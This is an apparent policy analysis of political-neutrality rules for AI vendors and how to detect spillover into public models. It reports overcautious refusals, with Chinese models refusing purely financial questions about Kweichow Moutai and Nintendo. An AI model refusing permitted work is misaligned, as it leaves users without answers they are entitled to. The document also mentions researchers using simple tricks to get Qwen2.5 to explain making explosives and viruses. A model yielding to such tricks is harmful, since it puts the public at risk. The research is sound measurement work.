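Phan and colleagues didn't test honesty. They told the model that wrote the slanted examples not to make false claims, so the midpoint should lie between two selective accounts rather than between a truth and a lie. A developer that left out this precaution could teach a model to settle halfway between true and false claims. Phan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which training a model to be truthful made it lean further left. A vendor that pursues both of the order's principles may therefore have to correct for the effect that training for one has on the other.

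Political refusals in Chinese models have had rare but plainly bad side effects. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that eight Chinese models refused purely financial questions 18 times in 23,736 attempts, while no other model refused any. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping. When the researchers used Kimi K2.6 through Moonshot's own service, it also refused six questions about Nintendo for no apparent reason. At least some of these refusals came from filters, because they depended on how the researchers accessed the model. A bank could avoid those refusals by running the weights itself.

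Training a model to refuse political requests doesn't seem to make it safer in general. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most weren't the hardest to trick. Colville and colleagues used simple tricks to get Qwen2.5 to explain in English how to make explosives and deadly viruses, but the same tricks failed in Chinese. The newer Qwen3 lacked many of these weaknesses in English and was also stricter about politics, so the two kinds of control can improve together, but a developer apparently has to work on each.

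### What would show a spillover

Researchers first need a dated record of what the public models said. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends putting the same questions to models daily or weekly, because companies change them often and nobody can recover last year's answers. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, offer a way for outsiders to detect deliberate steering by looking for shifts in a model's answers across many related questions, so they don't need access to the weights or the system prompt.

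A record alone wouldn't separate the order's effect from that of other changes at the time. Suppose federal suppliers' models give one-sided answers to 50% of a set of US political questions before the order and 35% afterwards. If the figure for developers that don't sell to the US government falls from 50% to 40% over the same period, only 5 of the 15 points could be due to the order. The evidence would be stronger if suppliers' models changed more on American controversies than on French ones, for example, and if the change followed a clear date such as OMB's deadline of March 11, 2026.

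Researchers should also put the same questions to a vendor's government service, its public chatbot and the underlying model on its own. If only the government service changed, the federal rule didn't affect what the public gets. Internal documents would be better evidence, especially a plan that gives the rule as the reason for retraining the general model. Agencies can already ask vendors for some of this information under OMB's memo, but they don't have to publish the answers.

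The memo's expiry in December 2027 could provide another test. If OMB lets it lapse and vendors then relax their public models while users' preferences stay the same, the rule was probably constraining those models.
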